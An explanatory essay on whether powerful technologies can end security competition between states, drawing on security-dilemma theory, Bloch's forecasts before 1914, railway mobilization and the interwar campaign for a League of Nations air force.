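# Whether transformative technologies will carry forward rivalry and security competition between states

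## What security competition is, and how a technology might end it

Security competition is the effort of states to gain military power, allies and territory because they fear one another. It can last for decades without a war, diverting money and talent from other uses throughout. Scholars of international relations disagree about whether it is a permanent feature of life between states, and they renew the debate with every powerful new technology. Some expect states to treat the next invention as they treated the last, racing to get it and copying whoever gets it first. Others think a few technologies change states' circumstances so much that competing in this way no longer benefits them.

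The dispute dates to the paper that coined the term "security dilemma", *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (Herz, 1950), which appeared five years after the first atomic bombs fell and began by discussing the bomb. Herz saw a world split in two and armed with atomic weapons as an extreme case of a very old problem, which had appeared wherever groups lived side by side with no higher unity over them. On that view, the bomb raised the stakes of security competition but did not change its cause.

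### Anarchy and the security dilemma

Theorists call the condition that Herz described anarchy. They mean that no authority above states can protect them or enforce their agreements, not that there is chaos. John Mearsheimer, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, tells students there is no "night watchman" above states, according to a profile on the website of CNAS (2012), a Washington think tank. The opposite of anarchy is hierarchy, the order inside a country, where a citizen under attack can call the police.

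Herz's security dilemma can arise even when nobody wants conquest. A group under anarchy worries that others will attack or dominate it, so it gathers power to be safe. That power makes its neighbours less safe, and they prepare for the worst, which gives the first group more reason to worry than it had at the start.

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) illustrates the idea with a British army memorandum of March 1903 about railways to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain built a line, it would gain a considerable defensive advantage at considerable cost. If only Russia built one, it would gain a considerable offensive advantage. If both built, the two lines would cancel out, and Britain would have spent a good deal of money without improving its position. That was still better than letting Russia build alone, so the memorandum favoured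 building. W. G. Nicholson, the officer who wrote it, called a British railway defensive and a Russian railway to the same place offensive. Jervis points out that Nicholson did not mention a fourth possibility, in which neither country builds and both keep the money.

Even if Nicholson had thought of it, Britain would still have had to rely on Russia's word, and on the word of whoever governed Russia ten years later. Jervis stresses that leaders who sincerely want to keep things as they are cannot bind their successors, and that no court can do it for them.

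### What technology does to the dilemma

Jervis's main contribution was to show that the security dilemma can be mild or severe. Its severity depends largely on the offence-defence balance, which is how easy it is, with the technology of the time, to attack and take territory compared with defending and holding it. Jervis proposed measuring this balance by how much a state must spend to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces that could attack.

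Some invented figures show why the answer matters. Russia adds £100 million of troops and track on the frontier, and Britain offsets them with £50 million of forts and guns. That purchase worries Russia a little, so Russia spends another £25 million, Britain spends £12.5 million, and so on until the race ends, with about £200 million spent in total. Now suppose the two governments are no more hostile than before, but each must spend £1.50 to offset £1. The purchases grow from £100 million to £150 million, £225 million and £337.5 million, and only exhaustion or war stops them.

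Jervis distinguished this from the question of whether a state with a given set of forces does better to strike or to wait. The money ratio drives arms races, while an advantage in striking first drives crises, because each side fears that the other will attack and so has a reason to attack first.

The balance between offense and defense depends mainly on technology and geography. Technology also affects whether a state can tell a defensive posture from an offensive one. A fortress is recognizably defensive because it cannot be used to invade, but a railway can carry troops to attack or to defend. Jervis combined the two variables, the balance and whether defensive and offensive postures can be told apart, to describe four possible worlds.

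| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive and defensive forces look alike | Doubly dangerous: even contented states behave like aggressors | The dilemma remains, but contented states can often all be safe |
| Offensive and defensive forces look different | No dilemma, though aggression can still succeed; others get some warning | Doubly stable |

Jervis thought that most of history came closest to the top right. Europe before 1914 resembled the top left, because its leaders believed that attack would win quickly. Jervis argued that they would have been in the bottom right if they had understood their weapons. So a technology that favours peace does little to bring it about until governments understand the technology's effects.

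### Where rivalry comes from

All this assumes that the trouble lies in the situation of states, but it might lie elsewhere. In *Man, the State and War*, Waltz (1959) sorted explanations of war into three "images": human nature, the internal make-up of states, and the anarchic system in which states exist. Waltz later founded structural realism, the theory that anarchy and the distribution of power explain how great powers behave more than leaders or ideologies do. In the 1959 book, though, anarchy only permits war, since nothing is there to prevent it, and the immediate cause is something like a greedy ruler or a troubled regime.

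What a technology could achieve depends on which of the three is right. If war comes from human nature, giving everyone a safe treatment that makes people less aggressive would go a long way towards ending it. If war comes from anarchy, two gentle populations would still have no authority above them, and each would have to ask whether the other would stay gentle. A technology that made every government open and democratic would run into the same difficulty. Waltz wrote in a 2001 preface that peace under anarchy would require "the uniform and enduring perfection of all" states, and the hard part is making that perfection last. The thesis that the security dilemma will survive into an age of enhanced human beings rests on this structural explanation of war.

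Waltz added that states may go to war because they fear that a balance they can tolerate now will later turn against them. A technology still in the laboratory can therefore intensify a rivalry, even if it never works, provided that enough people in power expect it to work.

### Can the competition fall to zero?

*The Iron Cage of International Anarchy* (Mearsheimer 2026) makes the fullest recent case that security competition is permanent, tracing great-power competition over 226 years, from 1800 on. India's World's summary of the article lists four periods: an old multipolar system until 1945, two superpowers until 1991, American predominance from 1992 to 2016, and a new multipolar system of the United States, China and Russia since 2017. There were nine great-power wars in the first period. The superpowers fought no wars with each other during the Cold War, but they competed intensely.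 Mearsheimer concludes that states in anarchy "have no choice but to compete" and expects the next fifty years to be more dangerous than the last fifty. Railways, aircraft and nuclear weapons all arrived within the 226 years, so the record bears on whether a new technology might end the competition.

However, the record of great-power competition has a gap. By Mearsheimer's own count, there was only one great power from 1992 to 2016, so it had no peer to compete with. *War and International Politics* (Mearsheimer, 2025) describes great-power competition as "back with a vengeance", which implies that it had stopped. The history supports the narrower claim that competition returns once there are two or more great powers. That claim is still strong, but it leaves open how a lasting change in the number of great powers would affect competition.

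The two articles also differ on the root cause of security competition. The 2026 article emphasizes anarchy, while the 2025 article emphasizes the nature of politics, which Mearsheimer regards as thoroughly conflictual, with violence always possible. A world authority would remove the cause if it is anarchy, but if the cause is politics, the violence would continue as civil war.

Sebastian Rosato (2026) argues against Jervis in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma* that great powers are always under the security dilemma and that it almost invariably makes them compete for the means to security. Rosato tests this against the record from 1871 to 1990 and finds that structural realism explains it better than the offence-defence balance does. But Rosato's claim is that they compete *more or less intensely*, which removes much of the disagreement with Jervis. Both accept that the intensity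 varies, but Jervis thinks that technology can push it so low that states "largely escape from the state of nature", while Rosato thinks that it always stays above zero. Rosato's historical review also stops in 1990, so it leaves out the quarter-century in which great-power competition was weakest.

Charles Glaser, who sides with Jervis, treats the disagreement as a question about the rival's motives. According to *Fear Factor* (Glaser 2024), the standard advice for dealing with a greedy state is to deter it. An insecure state is a harder problem, because the military build-up that would deter a greedy rival makes an insecure one more afraid. A technology that let a state protect itself without threatening anyone would help a great deal with an insecure rival, but with a greedy one it would help only as far as the defence held.

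Realists also disagree among themselves about how much power states want. *The Best Defense*, a review of Mearsheimer in The National Interest, notes that all structural realists accept self-help, the need of each state to look after its own security, but differ over whether states want just enough power or as much as they can get. Mearsheimer takes the second view, called offensive realism. Offensive realists reason that no state can know another's intentions, that survival comes before everything else, and that the surest way to survive is to dominate.

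Economics suggests three objections to offensive realism. First, even if dominance is worth having, trying for it may not be sensible. Of the five modern bids for regional dominance that Mearsheimer discusses, those of Napoleon, the Kaiser, Hitler and imperial Japan ended in disaster. Only the United States succeeded, and it had weak neighbours. Second, states' intentions are uncertain but not unknowable. Canadians, for example, can reasonably feel fairly sure that the United States will not invade. If intentions were unknowable, states could not plan around one another, yet the theory needs them to be shrewd planners. The third objection seems the most important for technology. Offensive realism assumes that states will not trade security for any amount of other goods, whereas economists assume that people trade goods off against one another and want each extra unit a little less. If states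 are like that, a technology that makes security cheap should lead them to buy enough of it and then spend their money elsewhere.

### Two challenges to the realist picture

Alexander Wendt accepts that states compete today but denies that anarchy is the reason. In *Anarchy is what States Make of it*, Wendt (1992) notes that American military power means one thing to Canada and another to Cuba, and that British missiles do not trouble Washington as Soviet missiles did. The weapons are alike and anarchy is the same in each case, but states differ in whether they regard each other as enemies, which they learn from how they have treated each other. Wendt describes a range of security systems, from competitive ones, in which one state's gain is another's loss, to cooperative ones, in which states treat the security of each as a shared responsibility. In a later book, *Social Theory of International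 Politics*, Wendt argues that states can move from enmity towards friendship through interdependence, a common fate, growing similarity and self-restraint. Technology could plausibly strengthen the first two.

Fiammenghi's *Anarchy is what states make of it*, a reply that borrows Wendt's title, accepts that claim only "in a trivial sense", since security competition would end if every state refused to compete. Realists worry about the state that does not refuse. Wendt raises a version of this worry too, allowing that when states first meet, only the self-regarding ones may survive. But realists still have difficulty explaining the friendship of Canada and the United States, which live next to each other under anarchy without an arms race.

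In the interview *Theory Talk #60*, Daniel Deudney argues that technology has changed politics by changing power in leaps, and that habits from a less connected age have not caught up. He calls this "bounding power", a phrase that also refers to power that people keep within bounds. Republics have long kept their citizens safe by having the holders of violent power restrain one another. How widely this restraint must extend depends on material conditions, and once machines have connected the world as tightly as a town, security requires it across the whole planet. Where destructive power outgrows the state, the state can no longer keep its people safe alone.

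Even if this argument is right about what security would require, states may not do it. A realist can fully agree about the danger and still predict that each government will wait for the others to disarm.

### Four ways out

A technology could end security competition in four ways, and people who predict an end to rivalry often switch between them without noticing.

A technology might end security competition by making war too destructive to fight. Jervis argues that no state can defend against nuclear weapons, but that attacking makes no sense when the attacker will be destroyed in return, so their effect resembles that of a world in which defence dominates. Scholars still dispute whether this calmed the superpowers or merely moved their contest elsewhere.

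States might hand the technology to a common authority, so that no state has it to use against another. The handover is difficult because each state has to give up its own capability while it still doubts that the others will, and Nicholson's logic of 1903 applies at every step.

Security competition might end if one actor won outright and imposed an order on the rest. American predominance after 1991 was a partial case, and it lasted until China grew rich enough to be a rival. A technology that made such a lead permanent would prevent rivals from catching up in this way. But the mere prospect of it gives everyone else reason to race or to strike early.

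Alternatively, a technology might remove the causes of security competition. It might end scarcity. Jervis traces part of Japan's drive into China and Southeast Asia to the fear of losing supplies in wartime, and a country that could make everything at home would not have that fear. Good enough surveillance or verification might remove mistrust, although knowing what a government intends today does not tell us what the next one will intend. Finally, a technology might remove decision-makers' own aggression.

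A common authority or outright victory would replace anarchy with hierarchy. Making war too damaging to be worthwhile, or removing the causes of conflict, would leave anarchy in place but remove its effects. A structural realist can therefore accept that either form of hierarchy would end security competition, doubting only that states would reach it peacefully, but deny that the other two routes could ever fully remove anarchy's effects.

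### What would count as evidence

The absence of war is poor evidence that competition has ended. The United States and the Soviet Union competed for more than forty years without fighting each other. States must also pay for arms even while such a peace holds. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* presents a formal model of two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. In the model, states do best when defence has a large advantage, because small arsenals are then enough to keep the peace. They do worse when attack has a large advantage and war is likely, and worst somewhere in between. A technology that shifted the balance part of the way towards defence could therefore leave both states worse off than before.

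States' behavior in peacetime is better evidence of whether they are still rivals. Competitors build forces with a particular enemy in mind, plan for war against it, recruit allies against it and try to keep their best technology out of its hands. Where rivalry has ended, governments stop doing these things and accept risks that a frightened state would refuse, such as an unguarded border or reliance on the other side for vital supplies. The change must also last after a new government comes in or one side grows much stronger, so two friendly decades under the same leaders are weak evidence that rivalry has ended.

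Rivalries also end through defeat, occupation, exhaustion or the appearance of a worse enemy, so people can wrongly credit a technology that was merely present at the time. It helps to check whether the rivalry eased before or after the technology spread, and whether other pairs of states with the same technology went on competing.

The claim that rivalry shaped a technology needs separate evidence. Useful signs are who paid for the work, how secret it was, whether military needs determined the design, and whether governments rejected a shared or slower path because they feared a rival would not take it. A technology that rivalry produced may still weaken rivalry, and one with civilian origins may become another thing states race to acquire.

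However, if realists may count every quiet period as low-intensity competition, no history could ever prove them wrong. The fair standard is to treat competition between two powerful neighbours as over once they have stopped arming and planning against each other and this has lasted through changes of leader and of relative strength, even if something might conceivably revive it. Nobody can observe any of this for technologies that do not exist yet, so the remaining questions are which of the four ways of ending competition a forecast relies on and whether that way has ever worked.

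## Railways, telegraphs and modern firepower before 1914

Between the 1840s and 1914, railways, telegraphs and fast-firing guns changed how European states moved armies, sent orders and fought. Some people expected these inventions to end war. They relied on two of the four routes out of security competition: the telegraph would remove mistrust, and the new weapons would make war too ruinous to fight.

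When the first transatlantic cable opened in August 1858, President James Buchanan told Queen Victoria that it might prove "a bond of perpetual peace and friendship" between their countries. In the text The Spectator printed that month, he also wanted all Christian nations to declare the cable neutral, so that messages could pass even during hostilities. By 31 August the British government was using the cable to send messages about moving troops from Canada, according to a log Bill Burns has put online.

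Some people hoped that fear of more powerful weapons would prevent war. Alfred Nobel, the inventor of dynamite, believed in deterrence, according to Global Governance Forum's *Bertha von Suttner*, a profile of the Austrian peace campaigner. Suttner said in 1906 that Nobel had gradually come to support the peace congresses and their aims of international justice and smaller armies. Richard Gatling, who patented an early machine gun in 1862, hoped that one man with a gun would replace a hundred and that armies would shrink. Rudyard Kipling wrote to the journalist W. T. Stead that war would cease once someone invented a machine that infallibly killed half the combatants in every battle. Stead passed this on to Jan Bloch, a Warsaw banker and railway financier who had spent eight years studying whether ordinary rifles and guns already had much the same effect.

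### Bloch's argument

Bloch's six-volume *The Future of War* came out in Russian in 1898. The last volume appeared in English a year later as *Is War Now Impossible?*, prefaced by a long conversation between Bloch and Stead. The English title overstates the thesis. Bloch set aside colonial campaigns and small states, and accepted that the great powers could start a war with one another. He argued that they could no longer win it on the battlefield, and that trying would break up even the winner's society.

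Bloch's argument starts from the infantry rifle. A soldier of the 1890s could fire twelve times as many shots a minute as one in 1870. Older rifles fired bullets in a high curve, so at long range they were dangerous only near where they landed. The new bullets flew almost flat and could hit anyone standing along their path for a mile or more. Smokeless powder hid the shooter. Bloch gave inconsistent figures for artillery, making the guns 116 times as deadly as in 1870 in one place and 12 to 15 times in another, but even the lower figure would support his argument.

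Modern firepower helps a defender more than an attacker, because the defender can lie in a trench while the attacker has to cross open ground. Bloch cited a calculation that 100 men in a trench could put 336 out of 400 attackers out of action while they crossed 300 yards, leaving 64 to fight the men in the trench. To succeed, attackers would need to outnumber defenders by about eight to one. In Jervis's later terms, defence had an enormous advantage, which ought to have made the security dilemma mild.

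Bloch therefore expected both armies to dig in, separated by a belt of ground about a thousand paces wide that nobody could cross alive. Flanking attacks would rarely work, since a small company could hold out until reinforcements came. The frontier fortresses behind the trenches would each take at least 120 days to capture. He expected a war of two years or more.

Bloch expected that supplies would then decide the war. The two European alliances would mobilize about ten million men, and keeping each in the field cost about eight shillings a day. The total would be £4 million a day, or £1.46 billion a year, more than the cost of all Europe's wars between 1815 and 1878 combined. Governments would have to borrow in a collapsing market and then print money, so prices would soar. Food would run short too. Without imports, Germany would have lacked bread for 102 days of 1895, and mobilization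 would take perhaps half of its strong farm workers. Industrial towns, which grew no food and had the most socialists, would go hungry first. Bloch expected the war to end in "the bankruptcy of nations and the break-up of the whole social organisation".

Edwin Mead, who introduced an American edition of *The Future of War in Its Technical, Economic and Political Relations*, credited the book with helping to bring about the Hague peace conference of 1899. The conference set up a court of arbitration, which states were free to ignore, and did not limit the size of armies.

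### What the war confirmed and refuted

Bloch died in 1902. Twelve years later the fighting in France went much as he had described. About 27,000 French soldiers died on 22 August 1914 alone, most of them attacking, and by the end of the year trenches ran from Switzerland to the sea. On 1 July 1916, the first day of the Battle of the Somme, the British army suffered more than 57,000 casualties, including over 19,000 dead. The war lasted more than four years and killed between nine and ten million soldiers. Hunger spread in Germany and Austria, and four empires fell. During the war, *Science and the Great War*, a lecture on the British war effort, returned to Bloch's suggestion that economic pressure might have to settle what fighting could not.

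Bloch's political forecast was much less accurate. He thought that a few massacres would teach armies never to press an attack again, but commanders kept ordering attacks for four years and most soldiers obeyed. He also thought that states could not pay for such a war. When Stead objected that bankrupt states had often fought and sometimes won, Bloch dismissed the precedent as belonging to a different age. Yet by 1917 the British government alone was spending over £2 billion a year, though prices were much higher by then. Governments had far more power to tax, borrow and ration than Bloch, a banker writing in the 1890s, had expected.

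Bloch was also wrong about Russia. He judged that it could bear a great war better than its neighbours because it exported grain, but it was the first great power to collapse. Russia had grain in the countryside, but the overloaded railways could not bring enough of it to the cities, and the revolution of 1917 began amid protests over bread. Although Bloch had described this danger and mentioned Russia, he still expected its grain surplus to protect it.

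The stalemate ended in 1918, when the Allies learned to combine artillery, tanks, aircraft and infantry well enough to drive the German army back. The war therefore ended in victory on the battlefield as well as in exhaustion. Britain and France emerged poorer but with their political systems intact.

The First World War was nearly as destructive as Bloch had predicted, but that destruction could not deter leaders who did not expect it. It did not end the rivalry between states either. Germany was rearming openly by 1935, and people who still hoped for a weapon too terrible to use now placed that hope in the bomber.

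### Why the general staffs planned to attack

Europe's generals knew what modern rifles could do. At Bloch's request, the Tsar had a council of experts examine the book, and by Bloch's account they wanted every staff officer to have it. Their one strong disagreement was over the bayonet, which General Dragomirov, a veteran of the old school, still thought would decide battles.

In his essay *Men against Fire*, the historian Michael Howard argued that army staffs had studied the Boer War and the Russo-Japanese War closely, and had concluded that attacks under modern fire could still succeed if the troops accepted terrible losses, as when Japanese infantry stormed Russian trenches and won. Armies therefore came to see firepower as a problem of morale, and trained men to keep advancing.

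Bloch's belief that a long war meant ruin was supposed to stop governments from fighting, but it gave planners a further reason to attack. A state that had to win quickly could not do so by staying in its trenches. Alfred von Schlieffen, a former chief of the German general staff, argued in 1909 that modern economies could not sustain a long war of attrition, and he therefore wanted quick, decisive campaigns. In France, a minister named Burdeau once appointed a committee of economists to study how the country would feed itself in a war, and Bloch reported that the army's objections halted the inquiry.

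By 1914 war plans were aggressive almost everywhere. Russia had replaced a cautious opening with an immediate double invasion of Germany and Austria-Hungary, and France's Plan XVII called for a headlong offensive into Germany (Stevenson 2016, *Land armaments in Europe, 1866-1914*). Germany had long intended to send its main forces through Belgium into France.

### Railways and the timing of war

All these plans depended on railways, and rivalry shaped the railways in turn, though less at the start. In 1842 the French politician Adolphe Thiers urged parliament to build first from the Channel to the Mediterranean, partly to keep traffic out of German hands and partly to move troops. The deputies voted this down by 222 to 152, because most preferred to spread the benefits of rail more evenly (Mitchell 1992, *The Great Train Race*).

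Prussia's victories gave military needs a higher priority in railway planning. Fast mobilization by rail helped give the Germans a two-to-one superiority in the opening battles of 1870. Within a decade the French government had adopted the Freycinet Plan, a programme of subsidized branch lines in which nearly 8,000 kilometres were to serve as a covert military network. Rivalry also kept useful lines from being built. Merchants on both sides of the Vosges mountains wanted a railway through them. French military planners rejected all nine available routes because any of them might carry a German army towards the fortress of Epinal, and proposed a tenth that stayed on French soil. Mitchell records that the dispute ended in gridlock.

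European track grew from 105,000 to 290,000 kilometres between 1870 and 1914, according to Ham's *War by train timetable*. Much of that growth was commercial, so it is weak evidence of military motives, and the capacity of each line is more telling. The National Archives' *Railways and the mobilisation for war in 1914* quotes the historian Martin van Creveld's estimate that a double line could carry 12 trains a day in 1870 and 60 on the eve of the First World War. *A fruitful collaboration* describes how even Britain, with private railways and a small army, had secret mobilization timetables ready by 1914.

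Commerce still kept some independence from military rivalry. From about 1900, French railway companies bought a third of their locomotives from Germany, despite protests that this weakened French industry. Private companies made these purchases while the two armies went on planning against each other, so relying on a rival for vital equipment was not the sign of fading rivalry that it would normally be.

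The most dangerous railways were those not yet built. In December 1913 France and Russia agreed to build lines, funded by French loans, that by 1917 or 1918 would bring Russian divisions to the front up to 30 per cent faster. Germany planned to defeat France before Russia was ready, so every day Russia saved made the plan less workable. Stevenson shows that Moltke the Younger, the chief of the German general staff, was telling the chancellor in 1914 that the army was in a relatively strong position, while Russia's new lines and larger army were still some years off. The railway programme had created the fear Waltz described, that a tolerable balance will later turn against a state.

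Timetables also left little time for diplomacy. Russia ordered general mobilization on 30 July 1914, and Germany sent it a twelve-hour ultimatum the next day and declared war on 1 August. When the Kaiser asked that day whether the army could deploy against only Russia, Moltke answered that nobody could improvise the deployment of a million men. The historian A. J. P. Taylor concluded that railway timetables had imposed the war on Europe's statesmen.

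Stevenson (1999), in *War by timetable?*, described railway building before 1914 as a race, and Stevenson's later work treats the arms race and the shifting military balance as a necessary but not sufficient condition of the war. Leaders still had to choose whether to fight. Russia had backed down over Bosnia in 1909, when its army was weak, but by 1914 its ministers felt strong enough not to. An earlier arms race, from 1887 to 1893, brought new rifles, army bills and war scares, but it ended in a fairly stable balance. The danger in 1914 came from both sides' belief that the Central Powers, Germany and Austria-Hungary, were in decline relative to their enemies.

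### Emulation, and how far competition selects technology

States that fear one another copy the weapons and methods of whichever state has been most successful, because falling behind is dangerous. Scholars call this emulation. After Prussia defeated Austria in 1866 and France in 1870–71, Austria-Hungary, France, Russia and Italy all adopted versions of its conscription system within about ten years. The small-bore magazine rifle spread faster. France introduced one in 1886, Germany and Austria-Hungary in 1888, Russia in 1891 and Britain in 1895.

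In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe used this kind of pressure to defend a limited form of technological determinism, the view that technology follows its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. Historians usually object that people choose which machines to build and how to use them. Dafoe accepted that this is true within a single ministry or firm. But he argued that, over many decades, countries that refuse a technology that brings wealth or military strength tend to fall behind, or to adopt it for fear of falling behind. Competition therefore selects which technologies spread, along with the institutions needed to use them. He called this military–economic adaptationism.

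Milner and Solstad argue in *Technological Change and the International System* that leaders do more to speed the adoption of new technology when competition between states is intense, because they want to avoid attack or coercion. Ding and Dafoe (2021) hold in *Engines of Power* that the deepest military effects come from general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, more than from particular weapons. Railways fit that description well, since their builders mostly wanted to move goods and passengers, but the same tracks could carry an army.

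Competition between states can also be slow and unreliable in selecting for better weapons, as it was before 1914. Prussia began issuing a breech-loading rifle in 1843. France did not issue one on a large scale until after Prussia beat Austria in 1866, more than twenty years later. The French rifle was better, but France failed to match Prussia's new steel artillery and lost the war of 1870–71.

Europe's armies invested little in some weapons that later proved very important. Stevenson notes that they adopted machine guns as standard after 1905 but bought few, and that only Germany acquired much mobile heavy artillery. Equipment probably took less than a quarter of continental army budgets, and the arms race of 1910 to 1914 was mainly about training more men and mobilizing them faster. Domestic politics also limited the buildup. The German War Ministry resisted a larger army for years, partly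 because it feared that the extra recruits would be less reliable for putting down unrest at home.

In peacetime, competing states can choose military methods only by what their governments believe will work. The great powers fought no wars against each other in Europe between 1871 and 1914, so their armies copied the methods that had won in 1870, including a reliance on attack that new rifles had made obsolete. Armies could ignore Bloch's description of the next war, published in 1898, because none had yet lost a war by doing so.

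The pressure also depends on having a competitor close enough to fear. Japan's armies used firearms on a huge scale in the late sixteenth century. Gun-making then dwindled under the Tokugawa shoguns, who unified the country and restricted contact with foreigners, and the weapons hardly improved for two centuries. Historians dispute how far the Japanese gave them up. American warships arrived in 1853, and within a generation Japan had a conscript army with modern rifles.

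## The plan for an international air force, 1919–1945

After the First World War, campaigners in Britain and France wanted to take bombers away from national governments and give them to the League of Nations, the association of states that began work in 1920. Their campaign was the first serious attempt to end military competition by putting a technology they believed was decisive under a common authority, but they greatly overestimated the power of bombing.

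### The knock-out blow

The theory of the knock-out blow was a reaction to the trenches, since aircraft could fly over them and attack the cities behind. As Holman (2010) describes it in *World police for world peace*, hundreds or thousands of bombers would strike without warning. Casualties might run into the millions. Civilians would lose the will to go on, and their government would surrender within days or weeks.

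P. R. C. Groves, a brigadier-general who had been Britain's air representative at the League, made the theory famous in The Times in March 1922. He also showed how small the Royal Air Force (RAF) was compared with the French air force. His remedy was to subsidize British airlines in peacetime, so that their aircraft could form a huge bomber fleet in wartime.

Stanley Baldwin, a former prime minister who was then a senior minister, gave the theory its best-known phrase in the House of Commons on 10 November 1932: "The bomber will always get through." Baldwin (1932), in *A Fear for the Future*, called this a matter of mathematics. He argued that bombers would fly at 20,000 feet or more, and that the defenders of a large town would have to search sectors of up to hundreds of cubic miles, often full of cloud, and could never send up enough fighters to catch them. The only defence, he said, was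 to "kill more women and children more quickly than the enemy". This is the worst of Jervis's four worlds, since the same bombers served for attack and defence. Baldwin concluded much the same, that fear might deter some people from war but would more probably make them want more weapons.

In the less well-known part of the speech, Baldwin said he thought that governments ought to abolish their air forces if they could, but that this would achieve little unless they also controlled airliners, which could be used as bombers. He had no scheme for doing so, and complained that nobody quite knew what "international control" meant. He had even less faith in rules against bombing. Britain had treated the Declaration of London, a set of rules for war at sea, as binding in 1914, but had gradually abandoned it by 1916.

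### Designs for a world police

Groves and other writers, most of them conservative, wanted Britain to match the largest air force within range. Much of the left wanted disarmament. A third group, with supporters in every party, wanted to internationalize aviation, which usually meant creating an air force under the League and putting airlines under international control.

The peacemakers of 1919 discussed giving the League its own forces but left each member free to decide whether to join in military action. In 1922 Lord Robert Cecil, who had helped to create the League, suggested that every member earmark aircraft to crush anyone who launched a sudden air attack. The psychologist William McDougall went much further in 1927, arguing that if states disbanded their air forces, no nation would try to resist a fairly small international one at a few well-chosen bases. This force would keep states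 from attacking one another while an international court settled their disputes. It would also protect civilization from "barbaric hordes", so McDougall evidently did not expect everyone to join.

The most persistent campaigner was David Davies, a philanthropist and former Liberal MP. In *The Problem of the Twentieth Century* (1930), Davies laid down five principles for an international police force:

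1. It must be stronger than any possible enemy, including members that broke the rules and outsiders such as the United States and the Soviet Union.
2. It must have no power to intervene in members' domestic affairs.
3. It must protect only the states that contributed to it, so that nobody could neglect their own share and rely on the rest.
4. The League must have sole command.
5. It must include armies and navies as well as aircraft, so that one country did not have to give up a large navy while another kept a large army.

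Under the first principle, the cost of the force depended on which states stayed outside it. In 1934 Philip Noel Baker, an academic and disarmament campaigner, estimated that 1,000 aircraft would be enough for Europe and would cost at most £20 million a year, a fifth of what European states were spending on their air forces. His estimate assumed that all states would disband their national air forces. By 1937 it was clear that Germany and Italy would not join, and L. E. O. Charlton, a former RAF air commodore, estimated that the force would need about 3,000 aircraft, a third more than the largest national air force had.

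Noel Baker also tried to ease the great powers' suspicions. The chief of staff would come from a smaller country, perhaps Sweden or the Netherlands, and the bases would be in smaller countries too, where no powerful government could seize the aircraft. The force would fly only fighters, since its only opponents would be converted airliners. If those got through and kept bombing, he expected the League, as a last resort, to mobilize the rest of the world's civil aircraft and bomb the aggressor's cities.

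### The French and Spanish plans at Geneva

When the World Disarmament Conference opened at Geneva in February 1932, André Tardieu, the French war minister, put forward a plan. The League of Nations' *Proposals of the French Delegation* (1932) sorted aircraft by weight and left the conference to fill in the figures. The League would take over the heaviest bombers and decide where to station them and who would command them. States could keep medium aircraft only if they promised to lend them to the League for joint action against an aggressor, and League inspectors would monitor those aircraft permanently. States would keep their light military aircraft. Large airliners would belong to an international service, and the League could requisition them at any time.

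The plan's escape clause let a state that was bombed in breach of the rules use all its aircraft, including those it had promised to the League, as soon as it notified the League. No government would have signed without such a clause. But if two states each accused the other of bombing first, both could take their aircraft back, and the League would have lost much of its strength just when it needed that strength.

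Six days later, Spain's proposal on aviation, a single line in the League of Nations' *Conference Documents* (1932), called for abolishing all military aviation and internationalizing civil aviation. This avoided the question of who would command a League air force, but it left nobody able to stop a state that cheated.

Both plans depended on controlling airliners, and a French paper of April 1932, the League of Nations' *Memorandum Relating to the French Delegation's Proposals*, explained why. Anyone could turn a civil aircraft into a military one by arming it. Air forces therefore had to keep growing to match the progress of civil aviation, even if no government was building bombers.

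In July the conference resolved to prohibit aerial bombing, provided it could find safeguards against the misuse of civil aircraft. A second French plan followed on 14 November, four days after Baldwin's speech. Under the League of Nations' *Memorandum by the French Delegation*, states would hand their bombers to the League, volunteers of many nationalities would fly them under a quota system, and a European Air Transport Union would manage public air transport on the continent.

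Britain replied in March 1933 with a draft treaty that put the problem off. Under the League of Nations' *Draft Convention Submitted by the United Kingdom Delegation* (1933), a commission would work out how to abolish military aircraft if it could find an effective way to supervise civil ones, and would set limits if it could not. In the meantime Britain, France, Italy, Japan, the Soviet Union and the United States would cut their air forces to 500 aeroplanes each. Germany, which the Treaty of Versailles barred from having an air force, would still have none. The draft also abolished bombing "except for police purposes in certain outlying regions", which would have let the RAF keep bombing rebels in places such as Iraq.

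### Why the conference failed

Controlling airliners effectively meant controlling a young industry that every large country wanted to lead. Baldwin told the Commons in March 1933 that international control must not hamper the fullest development of aviation (Hansard, 1933). Germany opposed internationalization outright, for reasons that, according to The Spectator's *More Disarmament Proposals*, "can hardly be exposed to a Disarmament Conference".

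Governments also questioned who would really command the force. According to Time's *Arms for Disarmament*, the Italians joked that there were already 57 armed states and Tardieu wanted to create a 58th, while the Germans asked where the disarmament was. The magazine itself thought the United States would never put its forces at the League's disposal. J. M. Spaight, a lawyer at the British Air Ministry, had argued in 1928 that the League would have to become a super-state before it could have an air force, so European federation had to come first. The pacifist Helena Swanwick warned that a government that expected the League to rule against it might attack before the League could act.

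The French were not wholly sincere either. In *France and the World Disarmament Conference of 1932-34*, Davies (2004) quotes Louis Aubert, who helped devise the Tardieu plan, admitting in private that its central idea of common action was "unreal" and only "real as a tactic". Davies still concludes that France made more concessions than any other great power. Britain ignored the Tardieu plan. Its cabinet had decided in December 1931, before the conference opened, to offer no security guarantees in Europe beyond those it had given at Locarno in 1925.

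Germany walked out of the disarmament conference in July 1932 because it had not been granted equal rights in armaments. It came back after Britain, France and the United States accepted the principle of equal rights in December, but Hitler was chancellor by the time the conference reconvened. France then asked for a four-year trial of the arrangements for supervising armaments, and Britain agreed. Germany left for good on 14 October 1933, and the conference adjourned for the last time the following June.

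The idea of an international air force stayed popular in Britain for some years. Labour promised an international air police force in its 1935 manifesto, and Winston Churchill became president of the British section of Davies's campaign group, the New Commonwealth, in 1936. But ministers had lost interest, and in June 1935 Anthony Eden declined to press for new talks on the plan (Hansard, 1935). After the Munich agreement of 1938, even Charlton wrote that Britain had to rearm faster.

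### What bombing did between 1939 and 1945

In 1937 British planners expected a German air attack to last sixty days and kill about 600,000 people. German bombs and missiles killed about 60,000 British civilians during the whole war.

Baldwin assumed that fighters would have to search the sky. Radar, which British scientists first demonstrated in 1935, showed controllers roughly where the raiders were, and in the summer of 1940 RAF fighters shot down so many that Germany could not sustain the losses. At night most bombers did get through, and the raids continued for eight months, but Britain did not collapse or sue for peace. The Allies bombed Germany much more heavily and killed several hundred thousand civilians, but the German government surrendered only after Allied armies had overrun most of the country.

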